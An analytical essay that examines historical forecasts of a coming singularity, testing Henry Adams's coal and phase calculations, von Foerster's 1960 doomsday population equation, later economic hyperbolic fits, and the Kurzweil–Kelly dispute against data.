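The first attempt is *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter headed 1904 in *The Education of Henry Adams*, a third-person memoir that Adams printed privately in 1907. He chose coal as his single measure of progress, arguing that people in the nineteenth century had already agreed to measure themselves by it. World coal output, he wrote, had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. The Standard Ebooks text gives those dates; some other editions print 1800 instead of 1840. Adams was counting useful power rather than tons, and he thought engines got three or four times as much power from a ton of coal in 1900 as in 1840.

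Adams tested his rate, a doubling every decade, on ocean steamers. In 1905 anyone could cross the ocean for a small sum on a steamer of 30,000 horsepower. Halving that figure for each earlier decade gives 15,000 horsepower for 1895 and, after seven halvings, 234 for 1835. Adams called this "accuracy enough for his purposes".

Adams guessed the rates for earlier times. He kept the ten-year doubling time as far back as 1820 and suggested a doubling every twenty-five or fifty years for the eighteenth century. He extended that slower rate back to 1400, before which he thought progress was hardly measurable. In his account, progress therefore grew exponentially in the nineteenth century, at about 7 per cent a year, but the doubling time shortened from one era to the next.

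We can check the coal figures against the Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World Energy Consumption 1800-2000*, which estimates that world coal use rose from 28 million tonnes of oil equivalent in 1840 to 480 million in 1900. That is a seventeen-fold increase, or a doubling about every fifteen years. If each ton also yielded three times as much power in 1900 as in 1840, useful power doubled every 10.6 years. If it yielded four times as much, useful power doubled every 9.8 years. Adams's estimate of ten years was good, provided that he was right about efficiency.

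The rate did not last. Total energy supply grew by 1.7 per cent in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, and Carbon Brief reports from the same review that coal grew by 0.7 per cent.

| Period | Coal use doubled every | All energy use doubled every |
|---|---|---|
| 1840–1900 | 15 years | 45 years |
| 1900–1950 | 53 years | 51 years |
| 1950–1970 | 34 years | 16 years |
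| 1970–2000 | 49 years | 36 years |
| At the growth rate of 2025 | 99 years | 41 years |

If Adams's ten-year doubling had continued, an ocean liner in 2025 would have had 123 million horsepower. Better engines could not have sustained that rate for long after growth in coal output slowed, because no engine delivers more energy than its fuel contains.

Coal was also a misleading measure of total energy use. In 1800 it supplied only 7 million of the 305 million tonnes of oil equivalent that the world used, and nearly all the rest came from wood and other plant matter. By 1900 coal use had grown 69-fold, but total energy use had grown less than fourfold. Adams later claimed a much larger increase, writing that society's power was "fully a thousand times greater in 1900 than in 1800" by any scientific standard, including calories.

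Adams also failed to foresee the next fuel, oil. Helen Thompson points out in Engelsberg Ideas' *Is energy the god of progress?* that Adams, absorbed in the dynamo, missed the switch from coal to oil in naval ships. World energy use grew fastest between 1950 and 1970, when oil overtook coal. Adams was right that energy use would accelerate again after 1900, but he predicted much too high a rate.

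### Phases of thought and their square roots

Adams finished "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" in January 1909, and his brother Brooks published it after Adams's death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). He took the idea of a phase from the American physicist Willard Gibbs. Ice, water and steam are three phases of one substance, which passes from one to another at a critical point of temperature and pressure. Adams proposed to treat human thought as a substance that changes phase in the same way.

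In the Religious Phase, people explained nature by unseen powers resembling themselves. The Mechanical Phase began around 1600 with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, and the Electric Phase around 1900 with the dynamo and radium. The Ethereal Phase would follow, and thought would then turn into pure mathematics and metaphysics. The phase's name comes from the ether, the invisible medium that physicists of the time believed carried light.

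Adams then assumed that the average motion of each phase is the square of the one before. He tried the values 6, 36 and 1,296, which would make the next 1,679,616, and he treated that as practically infinite. For the length of the phases he ran the rule the other way, so that each lasts the square root of its predecessor:

- Religious Phase: 90,000 years, which is 300 squared
- Mechanical Phase: 300 years, from 1600 to 1900
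- Electric Phase: √300, or about 17.3 years, ending in 1917
- Ethereal Phase: √17.3, or about 4.2 years, ending in 1921

Adams rounded the third figure to seventeen and a half. By his calculation, thought would come to "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921, and he added, "It may well be!"

Adams also considered what would happen if the Mechanical Phase ran for another hundred years, to 2000. It would then have lasted 400 years, followed by an Electric Phase of 20 years and an Ethereal Phase of about 4.5, ending in mid-2024. Adams wrote "about 2025". He thought the difference to the last term negligible. The last phase does grow by only four months, but its end date moves by 103 years.

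The limit is always the year the Mechanical Phase ends, plus the square root of that phase's length in years, plus the square root of that square root. Adams mentioned every boundary in the following table as possible.

| Mechanical Phase | Length | Electric Phase ends | Thought reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–1870 | 270 years | 1886 | 1890 |
| 1700–1900 | 200 years | 1914 | 1918 |
| 1600–1900 | 300 years | 1917 | 1921 |
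| 1500–1900 | 400 years | 1920 | 1924 |
| 1600–1950 | 350 years | 1969 | 1973 |
| 1600–2000 | 400 years | 2020 | 2024 |

Moving the start of the phase by two centuries changes the predicted date by six years, but moving the end changes it by almost as many years as the end is moved. If Adams had ended the phase in 1870, with the dynamo, his formula would have put the limit of thought nineteen years before he wrote the essay. Anyone who believes the old phase is ending in their own time will place the limit about twenty to twenty-five years ahead. This is the moving date of the always-near argument, and it results from the choice of boundary, because Adams measured nothing after 1900.

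Taking square roots causes a further problem, because the result depends on the unit of time. Adams counted in years and got 1921. In months, the Mechanical Phase lasts 3,600, the Electric Phase 60 and the Ethereal Phase fewer than 8, so thought reaches its limit in 1905. In decades, the same rule gives 1978.

The series also does not reach infinity at a finite date. Taking further square roots after 4.2 years gives phases of 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and since no phase is ever shorter than a year, the phases can go on for ever. The series ends in 1921 only because Adams stopped there, although his list of physical phases continued past the ether to space and "hyper-space". By contrast, the date in the 1960 population equation comes from a fit to data.

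The political theorist James P. Young finds the source of the square root "something of a mystery" and suspects that it came from Gibbs (*Henry Adams*, 2001). Adams himself appealed to "the usual electric law of squares", which relates the force between two charges to the distance between them and has no bearing on how long one period of history lasts compared with the next.

### A figure to be tested

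Adams presented all of this as speculation. He opened the 1904 chapter by warning that images "are not arguments, rarely even lead to proof", and in 1909 he said he was guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing". He had already tried another model, the comet of 1843, which fell towards the sun, swung round it and flew back the way it came. He discarded it because society had sped up far more than the comet did. If the scheme of phases also failed to fit the facts, he wrote, a physicist should assign new values and try again.

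Young notes that Adams expected his theory of history to "verify or disprove itself within thirty years". A doubling every ten years required useful power to rise eightfold between 1900 and 1930. Coal use rose 1.7-fold, so engines would have had to become almost five times as efficient to make up the difference.

Adams's letters show that he kept expecting the break to come soon. According to Burich's *Henry Adams' Annis Mirabilis* (1991), he reckoned in March 1900 that history had changed course in 1830, 1860 and 1890, and that the next term was "not 1920, but infinity". In November he wrote to John Hay, the Secretary of State, that the period from 1900 to 1930 would break its neck long before it was over. In 1909, the break was twelve years away by his main estimate.

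He was also unsure what the limit would be like. Thought might settle into the long stationary period that John Stuart Mill had expected, or the forces that people had released might change them as completely as heat changes water into steam. Mill's idea developed from the limits to growth that Smith and Ricardo had described. In 1904 Adams had mocked the men who expected a stationary period and "died in this faith", but five years later he allowed that they might be right.

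### Alarm, and the need to jump

In the 1904 chapter, Adams imagined the American of the year 2000, with unlimited power at their command, who would see the nineteenth century as on a level with the fourth, "equally childlike". He wondered what a teacher in 1900 could do for such a person, which led him to two remarks about adaptation.

Adams wrote that for a million or two years, every generation had struggled to gain power while "betraying the deepest alarm and horror at the power they created". If that is true, the alarm of any one generation is weak evidence that a break is coming, because earlier generations felt the same and carried on. But Adams offered no evidence for this claim, and many of his contemporaries felt no such horror. Hatch's *History, Science, and Metaphor* surveyed popular American magazines from 1893 and 1900, the years of the world's fairs in Chicago and Paris where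 Adams saw the dynamos. Most articles about electricity were complacently optimistic. In *Century Magazine* in June 1900, the inventor Nikola Tesla analysed humanity as a moving mass, much as Adams did, and concluded that its energy could grow without practical limit.

In the other remark, which closes the chapter, Adams wrote that the mind had reacted successfully for five or ten thousand years and that nothing yet proved that it would fail, "but it would need to jump".

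That condition makes the long record of alarm less reassuring. By Adams's figures, power grew by about half in thirty years when it doubled every fifty, slightly more than doubled when it doubled every twenty-five, and grew eightfold when it doubled every ten. People before 1800 had adapted to the slower rates, so their success is weak evidence that their descendants could manage the faster one, and even weaker evidence that they could manage a rate that kept rising.

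Adams's 1909 scheme shows the difficulty more clearly. He observed that society had passed from religious to mechanical to electrical thinking "without fairly realizing what had happened except in slow social and political revolutions", just as the argument from standpoint predicts. But the Mechanical Phase had lasted three hundred years, or twelve generations, while the Electric and Ethereal Phases together would last less than twenty-two years. A child born in 1900 would have lived through both by the age of twenty-one.

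Adams thought the average mind had already fallen behind. An ordinary person in 1850 could follow Davy or Darwin, he said, but not Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. But people can adapt to a technology without understanding the science behind it, as they did when they got used to electric light without learning Maxwell's equations.

### Forecast, metaphor or joke

The *American Historical Review* refused to publish the 1909 essay. Young is not surprised, since he considers much of it "manifestly nonsense" if taken literally. He finds its central idea, that phases of history are getting much shorter, more plausible. He also reports that the Adams scholar J. C. Levenson advised forgetting the chemistry and concentrating on the analogy. Hatch likewise thinks Adams succeeded with the dynamo as a metaphor but failed in "The Rule of Phase", where the scientific apparatus hides the metaphor.

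Some readers have suspected that Adams was joking. CliffsNotes' *Summary and Analysis Chapter XXXIII-XXXIV* reports that his biographer Ernest Samuels wondered whether the whole extreme approach might be satire. Brooks Adams confirmed that his brother "dearly loved paradox" and enjoyed startling his guests, but insisted that Henry was intensely serious about his philosophy. Brooks was not impartial, because he agreed with the conclusions and called the essays unanswerable. Henry did describe a companion work of 1910, on the running down of the world's energy, as a joke. Young replies that a joke its author has to explain to his close friends is not a very good one, and thinks the real target was the belief in inevitable progress. Satire would explain the absurdly precise date of 1921, but hardly the coal estimate, which was sober and nearly right.

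The philosopher William James, an old friend, told Adams that plotting history as a curve through points works only for "what is done and over", because the future may contain genuine novelties. The later history of energy supports his objection, since no curve drawn through coal output could have shown the rise of oil.

Historians also disagree about whether Adams was a determinist. In 1952 William Jordy presented him as a disappointed patrician who used science to prove that decline was inevitable. Burich argues that Adams had given up on fixed laws by 1900 and saw history as a series of breaks, after each of which the future no longer depends on the past. On that reading, the phases describe a failure of prediction, and their exact dates matter little.

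Writers on the technological singularity have taken the dates more seriously. In *Philosophy and the Singularity*, the philosopher Eric Steinhart calls Adams probably the first writer to describe such an event, and says the 1909 essay almost certainly contains the first picture of history as a curve approaching a vertical line. Hudson Institute's *Our Singular Century* uses the date 2025 and adds that ChatGPT "beat his predictions by a few years". But Adams reached 2025 only by assuming the Mechanical Phase would last until 2000. His main calculation ended the phase in 1900, which gives a date a century before ChatGPT.

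## The population equation that gave a date: 13 November 2026

Adams chose the boundaries that produced his date, whereas von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, got theirs by fitting an equation to two thousand years of population estimates. They calculated that if world population kept growing as it had since the time of Christ, it would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things.

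### Why more people meant faster growth

Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets larger, because its members compete for food and predators find them more easily. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply quickly at first, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought human populations might instead grow faster as they get larger. People communicate, so they can form coalitions, and a large enough coalition acts like a single player in a game against nature. More people would then mean better protection against hazards, better living conditions and faster growth.

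In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the number of people, N:

growth rate = aN, and therefore dN/dt = aN²

Here a is a constant. If the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so four times as many people join it each year. The equation is easiest to solve by following 1/N instead of N:

d(1/N)/dt = −a

So 1/N falls by the same amount every year. Anything that does so reaches zero on a definite date, T, and when 1/N is zero, N is infinite. Turning the result the right way up gives

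N = C / (T − t)

where C is 1/a. This is the formula for hyperbolic growth.

The three authors did not assume that the relation was exactly proportional. They used the more general form N = K/(T − t)^k and let the data determine all three constants. An exponent k of 1 gives the simple hyperbola. For data they collected 24 estimates of world population from encyclopaedias, almanacs and official yearbooks, after discarding any that seemed to copy one another. The best fit gave:

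- a date T of 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years
- an exponent k of 0.990, plus or minus 0.009
- a constant K of 179 billion, plus or minus 14 billion

The exponent was very close to 1, and the estimates typically lay about 7 per cent from the curve, a close fit for a period that included the fall of Rome, the Black Death and the Industrial Revolution.

The equation's result, 2026.87, falls in mid-November 2026, and its stated margin of error runs from spring 2021 to spring 2032. The choice of the 13th was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026).

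The authors also ran the equation backwards for fun. It gave about 200,000 people a million years ago and a solitary "Adam" 200 billion years ago, long before astronomers thought the universe began. Going forwards, the equation put one person on every square metre of land about eleven hours before the predicted end. The authors expected their great-great-grandchildren to be "squeezed to death" rather than to starve, since technology had kept people fed for a hundred generations and would presumably do so for three more.

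### The date Charlemagne could have found

Von Foerster and his colleagues claimed that, with their equation and the evidence available at the time, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They estimated that their own prediction was accurate to within about ten years.

If this is right, it answers the always-near argument, because the predicted date did not move forward with the observer. Estimates made from the standpoint of 800, 1600 and 1800 all give roughly the same year, and the later ones are more accurate.

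But the paper does not show the calculation, and the errors look suspicious. Charlemagne's error of 300 years was about a quarter of the time then remaining, as was Elizabeth's of 110, while Napoleon's of 30 was about an eighth. We would expect errors like these if each ruler already had the right value of K and only had to estimate the population, because a 25 per cent error in that estimate produces about a 25 per cent error in the time left. Nobody in 800 could have known K, which came from a fit to data that ran into the 1950s.

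A fairer test uses only data from before the observer's time. Two population estimates are enough to draw a straight line for 1/N and find the date when it reaches zero. The table lists dates calculated this way from Maddison's figures, along with two from *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). In that paper, Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, repeated the 1960 analysis with estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023.

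| Population data used | Extrapolated date |
|---|---|
| Maddison, years 1 and 1000 | about 7200 |
| Yakovenko, 10,000 BC to 1700 | 3130 |
| Maddison, 1000 and 1820 | 2104 |
| Maddison, 1820 and 1913 | 2042 |
| Maddison, 1820 and 1998 | 2036 |
| Yakovenko, 1700 to 2000 | 2030 |

The first row is not very reliable, because the growth it shows is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Even so, no medieval or Elizabethan observer could have calculated the 2026 date from the data alone. Yakovenko's fit to 1700 would have put the date more than fourteen centuries away.

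The later rows support von Foerster's prediction much better. A calculation made in 1913 would have been only fifteen years off. The predicted date came more than a thousand years closer when growth sped up after 1700, then stayed within a few decades of 2030 for as long as growth followed the new curve, so it did not keep receding as time passed.

Yakovenko finds the change of curve by plotting 1/N against time, a method physicists use for quantities that seem to be approaching infinity. Before 1700 the points fall along a gently sloping line. After a crossover that he puts in 1693, the line is four times as steep. If growth had continued along the earlier line, the world would now hold about 0.8 billion people instead of more than eight billion.

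He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. In support, he shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000, by 17.7 parts per million for each additional billion people. But this relation can't explain the crossover in 1693, because coal still supplied only about 2 per cent of the world's energy in 1800. Most of the acceleration in population growth in the eighteenth century, in China as well as in Europe, had causes other than coal.

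### Population leaves the curve

The equation did well for more than thirty years after it appeared. Here are its values beside later United Nations estimates.

| Year | 1960 equation | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 11.2 billion | 7.0 billion |
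| 2020 | 28.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

Until the 1990s, the world's population was slightly above the equation's curve. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the projections began to falter around 1993, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted date. Growth had been slowing for a couple of decades by then, but the population had started above the curve and took time to fall below it. The gap then widened quickly. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that to match the equation, the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

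Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak. He keeps the hyperbola for earlier centuries but adds a term that stops 1/N from reaching zero:

N = C / √((T − t)² + τ²)

When the date is far away, τ hardly matters and the curve is the old hyperbola. Close to the date, τ dominates and the population levels off. With T at 2030 and τ at 32 years, his full fit reaches a maximum of 8.23 billion in 2030. For comparison, he quotes the United Nations' 2024 projection of a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

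The population has already passed Yakovenko's maximum. It was about 8.3 billion in October 2026, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The comparison is slightly unfair, because Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run a little below those of the United Nations. A more serious problem is that his curve falls after the peak as steeply as it rose, reaching 5.8 billion by 2062, an average loss of about 75 million people a year. Only about 60 million people die each year now, so even if births stopped, the population would not fall that fast until many more people reached old age. The steep decline comes from the curve's mathematical symmetry, not from any study of births and deaths.

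Yakovenko replies in advance that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history. He also notes that the United Nations has been moving its forecast of the peak earlier. A peak this century is likely, but the hyperbola is a poor guide to its date.

### The control that nobody installed

Yakovenko's formula describes the slowdown but doesn't explain it. In News.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026* (2026), the demographer Dalkhat Ediev of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, says that population grew so fast in recent centuries mainly because far fewer children died. Once most children survive, reducing child mortality further adds few people. Growth can then speed up only if women have more children, which has a biological limit, so Ediev thinks the model behind the 2026 date could never have worked as a forecast.

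Birth rates then fell as well. In surveys across most of the world, people say they want about two children, and many countries now expect their populations to shrink.

Von Foerster and his colleagues had wanted something like this to happen, but thought it would take deliberate effort. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population that would keep births equal to deaths, which at the time meant cutting the birth rate by about half. They mentioned heavy taxes on families with more than two children, and expected the peoplo-stat to be extraordinarily difficult to establish. Some governments did try to limit births, China most forcefully, but fertility also fell in countries that left the decision to couples. As Cohen told Gibbs, von Foerster had not allowed for couples choosing to have smaller families.

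Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks this criticism misses the joke. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), he argues that von Foerster wanted to show that nobody can predict a self-regulating system by extrapolating from its past, and that people should control population growth before limited resources did. The 1960 paper supports the second point better than the first, because it presents this control as something people still had to build, not as something that would arise by itself.

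The economist Javier Birchenall, whom News.at also quotes, thinks the error was treating a temporary stage of demographic history as a timeless law. He finds nothing wrong with the mathematics. He adds that today's falling birth rates aren't a law either, and that nobody should simply extend them into the future.

### A clock that ticks once per doubling

Suppose that population had stayed on the curve. There is an argument that people could still never have reached the date.

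Imagine a clock that ticks each time the population doubles. On a hyperbola, each doubling takes half the remaining time. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the first tick comes after about 33 years, the second after another 17, and the next after 8, 4 and 2. The number of ticks since 1960 is

ticks = log₂(67 ÷ years left)

After ten ticks, 24 days remain, and after twenty, 34 minutes. Some time remains after every tick, so the clock never reaches the date. Growth on this clock is steady, because the population doubles at every tick. The singularity therefore appears when we measure time in years but not in doublings.

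People take about nine months to be born and decades to grow up, learn a trade and raise children, and none of this speeds up when population growth does. The standpoint argument would be correct if every life spanned the same number of population doublings and habits changed as fast as surroundings, because no doubling would then seem stranger than the one before. The table shows how much the world's population would grow during a sixty-year life if growth followed a simple hyperbola that ends in 2027.

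| Life of sixty years, ending in | Growth of population during that life |
|---|---|
| 1800 | 1.3-fold |
| 1900 | 1.5-fold |
| 1960 | 1.9-fold |
| 2010 | 4.5-fold |
| 2026 | 61-fold |

For most of history the date would have made no difference to anyone, but the two generations before it could not have missed its approach. A smooth curve does not guarantee a smooth experience, because the amount of change in one lifetime keeps growing. The clock would help the standpoint argument only if people could adapt faster in step with the change, and the curve cannot show whether they could.

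Yakovenko uses the length of a human life to explain why the curve had to break. He measures the pace of change by growth time, the time a population would take to grow 2.7-fold at its current rate. Ten thousand years ago it was about 2,800 years, so a person would hardly have noticed any lasting change. On the hyperbola, growth time equals the time left before the curve reaches infinity, so it was 300 years three centuries ago and 200 years a century later. He compares the process to turbulence, where large eddies break into smaller ones in the same pattern until they are so small that friction smooths them out. In this comparison, a human lifetime acts like friction, so growth cannot keep its pattern once the time left is about as long as a life. In his fit, the growth time never drops below 64 years.

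The comparison is only an analogy, but the biology of reproduction supports it, because a human population cannot double every six months. Population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 per cent a year, which corresponds to a growth time of nearly fifty years. Today the rate is under 1 per cent, and the growth time is again more than a century. By this one measure, the world now changes more slowly within a lifetime than it did when von Foerster was writing.

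### From people to output

Population left the hyperbola, but economic output might still follow one. The economist Michael Kremer supplied the theory in 1993 in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, which replaced von Foerster's loose idea of coalitions with an economic mechanism. It has three steps:

1. Each person has some small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast.
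2. In a poor farming society, better technology feeds more people instead of making each of them richer, as Malthus had argued.
3. Population therefore grows at a rate proportional to its size, which is the equation of 1960.

Kremer tested this on estimates going back a million years and found that growth rates rose with population until recent times. He also used a natural experiment: when the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa, the largest region, had the densest population and most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. Everyone on Flinders Island had died out. This evidence is suggestive at most, because there are only five cases and they differ in climate, crops and animals, but it doesn't depend on getting a date from a curve.

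The second step failed when richer parents stopped having more children, which broke the loop for population. Output could still grow hyperbolically if wealth could be turned into inventors in some other way, such as educating more people or building machines that invent.

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette (2001) fitted curves to population, world output and stock market indices, and concluded that all were compatible with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They expected a sudden change to some new kind of growth, since nothing could become infinite. David Roodman (2020), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modelled world output since 10,000 BC, allowing for random shocks. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman did not believe output would become infinite, but took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable over the long run than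 a century of steady growth in rich countries suggests.

The dates in these studies roughly agree, running from the 2020s to the 2060s, but the studies rely on much the same history. Recent growth does not support the dates. If output followed a simple hyperbola ending in 2047, it would grow by almost 5 per cent in 2026 and faster every year after that. The world economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year for decades, with no upward trend.

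The old data are also weaker than the narrow error margins imply. Nobody counted the world's people before modern times. The 1960 margin of five and a half years measures how far the estimates scatter around the chosen curve. It doesn't account for an error shared by all the estimates or for a wrong curve. Yakovenko cites Johansen and Sornette, who tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 and found exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. Each fit the population data up to 2000 reasonably well, so a small change in the exponent could move the date by twenty years.

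Estimates of early output are worse. DeLong derived much of his series for world output before the modern period from population figures, by assuming a link between population growth and income. A hyperbola fitted to that series therefore partly reflects the population curve. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the governance of AI, argued in 2020 that the figures are too poor to distinguish a smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps, such as the arrival of farming and then of industry. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed such a series of jumps in 2000, each followed by exponential growth at a faster rate.

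The difference matters for the standpoint argument because, under Hanson's account, there is no fixed date to find, and people living between two jumps cannot calculate the next one from the growth they see. Yakovenko's break around 1700 fits Hanson's jumps better than it fits a single curve, although growth after that break followed a hyperbola for three centuries.

### Friday the thirteenth

On 13 November 2026, about 8.3 billion people were alive and population growth was still slowing. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, where von Foerster was born, had planned a two-day meeting for the date. Its announcement, *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*, names Yakovenko as organiser and lists sessions on the mathematics of singularities, religion and popular culture, as well as "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time". The meeting was also meant to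 warn the public about the approaching population peak, the opposite of the danger it was named after. On the Thursday, some scientists in Vienna joked that they had already phoned their partners to say goodbye, according to LiFO's *Παρασκευή και 13 Νοεμβρίου 2026* (2026). The conference went ahead on the Friday, according to Life.ru's *В Вене собрались учёные обсуждать «несостоявшийся конец света»* (2026), which cited the Austrian broadcaster ORF.

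By Friday 13 November 2026, population had not followed the equation's curve for a generation, so there was no singularity that day for people to notice. The turning point had come in the 1960s, when the growth rate stopped rising after more than two centuries of acceleration. Few people recognised it at the time. Paul and Anne Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* made fear of runaway growth mainstream in 1968, just as that growth was beginning to slow.

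## Kurzweil, Kelly and Schmidhuber: is the singularity always near?

Von Foerster and his colleagues used population estimates. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil instead measured the time between important events to try to show that history was accelerating. His chart of these intervals in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) started a dispute with Kevin Kelly over whether an accelerating curve can have a special date at all. The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found a similar pattern but suggested that the acceleration might come from the way people remember the past.

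### The countdown chart

Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots each event as a point. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. The points run from the origin of life, two billion years before complex cells, to the personal computer, fourteen years before the World Wide Web. Those in between include the first mammals, *Homo sapiens*, farming, writing, printing and the telephone.

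Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, which means that each wait was a roughly constant share of the event's age:

wait until the next event ≈ k × years before the present

If k is one half, the next event comes about 5,000 years after an event that happened 10,000 years ago, and about 50 years after one that happened a century ago.

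Kurzweil had picked these events himself. To show that his choice did not matter, he made a second chart from fifteen lists, including those of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. It showed the same trend as a thicker line. A third chart used 28 "canonical milestones" that the physicist Theodore Modis made by merging related events from thirteen lists. The lists are less independent than they look, because two of the fifteen are Modis's own.

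Kurzweil concluded from this that the rate of major innovation was doubling every decade, and he expected the singularity in 2045. He wrote that growth would stay finite but become so fast that it would seem to rupture human history.

### A curve with no special point

Kelly replied with two arguments in an essay published on The Technium in 2006 and reposted in 2026. The first is that an exponential has the same shape everywhere, so on an ordinary chart it seems to shoot upwards wherever the chart ends. Kelly called the singularity "a phantom that will materialize anytime you observe exponential acceleration retrospectively". He illustrated this with drawings by Philip Winston. In the first drawing, progress becomes vertical in thirty years' time. When ten more years are added to the chart, the part that was vertical lies almost flat, and a new vertical part appears at the edge.

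Kelly's argument refutes Kurzweil's claim that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth turns explosive. The position of the knee depends on where the chart ends. If something doubles every decade, its curve passes a tenth of its final height 33 years before the right-hand edge, whether the chart ends in 1905, 2005 or 2105. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) shows that hyperbolic curves produce the same illusion. The stretch where growth seems to explode turns out to rise gradually when enlarged.

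Kurzweil's most quoted forecast has a similar weakness. He expected the twenty-first century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. But if the rate always doubles every decade, every century brings roughly that much progress, measured at the rate it started with, so someone in 1900 could have made the same forecast for the twentieth century.

### Benjamin Franklin's chart

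The time axis of Kurzweil's countdown chart runs backwards from the present. Kevin Drum (2005), in *The Singularity*, a post on the *Washington Monthly*'s blog, complained that it was a cheat to end the chart about thirty years before the book came out. Drum agreed with Kurzweil that intelligent machines were coming. But when he extended the line to the previous month, it implied that major inventions should now arrive about a week apart, and he asked why the singularity was still forty years away.

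Kelly reprinted Drum's version and took the idea further. He wrote that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have shown a singularity then. So would a chart drawn when radio was invented or when the first cities appeared.

We can try this with Modis's milestones, using the dates that the Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev reprints in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). The last two columns give each wait as a share of the milestone's age.

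| Milestone | Wait until the next | Share of age, seen from 2000 | Share of age, seen from 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, 9000 BC | 6,093 years | 55% | 56% |
| Wheel and writing, 2900 BC | 2,470 years | 50% | 52% |
| Greek democracy, 440 BC | 997 years | 41% | 45% |
| Zero and decimals, AD 560 | 901 years | 63% | 73% |
| Renaissance, 1461 | 314 years | 58% | 93% |
| Industrial Revolution, 1775 | 125 years | 56% | – |
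| Modern physics, 1900 | 50 years | 50% | – |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy, 1950 | 45 years | 90% | – |

The difference between 45 and 93 per cent is about a third of one step on a logarithmic axis, which is hardly visible on a chart covering billions of years. Kelly is therefore right that Franklin's chart would have looked about as straight as Kurzweil's and pointed to 1800.

But the waits give different dates. If they shrink steadily towards zero, any two of them are enough to calculate when they reach it. Combining the last wait that Franklin could have known, 314 years, with each of the four before it gives 1943, 2334, 2097 and 2029. These dates are spread over about four centuries, but none is near 1800. The chart points to the present only because its axis starts there. For Kelly to be right about the date as well, Franklin would have had to choose different events from Modis,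 with more of them close to 1800.

Kurzweil told Drum by email that it isn't valid to extend a line on these axes. A logarithmic time axis runs from ten years ago to one year ago, five weeks ago, four days ago and nine hours ago, but it never reaches the present, let alone the future. To make a forecast, Kurzweil said, one must plot time on a linear axis and check that the technology won't run into a limit.

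He was right that the extended line is not a forecast, but it can still test whether the pattern had continued. The Web came roughly sixteen years before Drum's post. If the wait after each event was about half the event's age at the time of the post, a comparable event was due around 1997, another around 2001 and several more by 2005. Kurzweil's list had none of them. He also told both critics that these charts show only that change has accelerated in the past. That concedes a good deal, and a chart with that purpose should not have "countdown" in its title.

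### A horizon that stays in place

Kurzweil replied to Kelly in May 2006 with *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006). He agreed that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, and that the singularity is not a discrete event. He wrote that infinity was irrelevant because he had meant the event horizon around a black hole, where densities are finite but it is difficult to see past the edge. He thought people could still reason about what lies beyond it. Of the three meanings of "singularity", he was using a mild form of the failure of prediction.

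He added that smooth growth becomes explosive once it reaches a level that transforms the world. His example was the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it was doubling every year from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million. The two periods look the same on a logarithmic chart, but the second affected far more people.

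Kurzweil is right here, and this limits Kelly's first argument. A curve with no special point can still cross a level that matters for some outside reason, and the date of the crossing doesn't depend on when someone looks at the curve. Someone who saw 10,000 nodes doubling yearly would have expected about 10 million in ten years. Someone who looked five years later would have seen 320,000 and expected 10 million in five years, on the same date.

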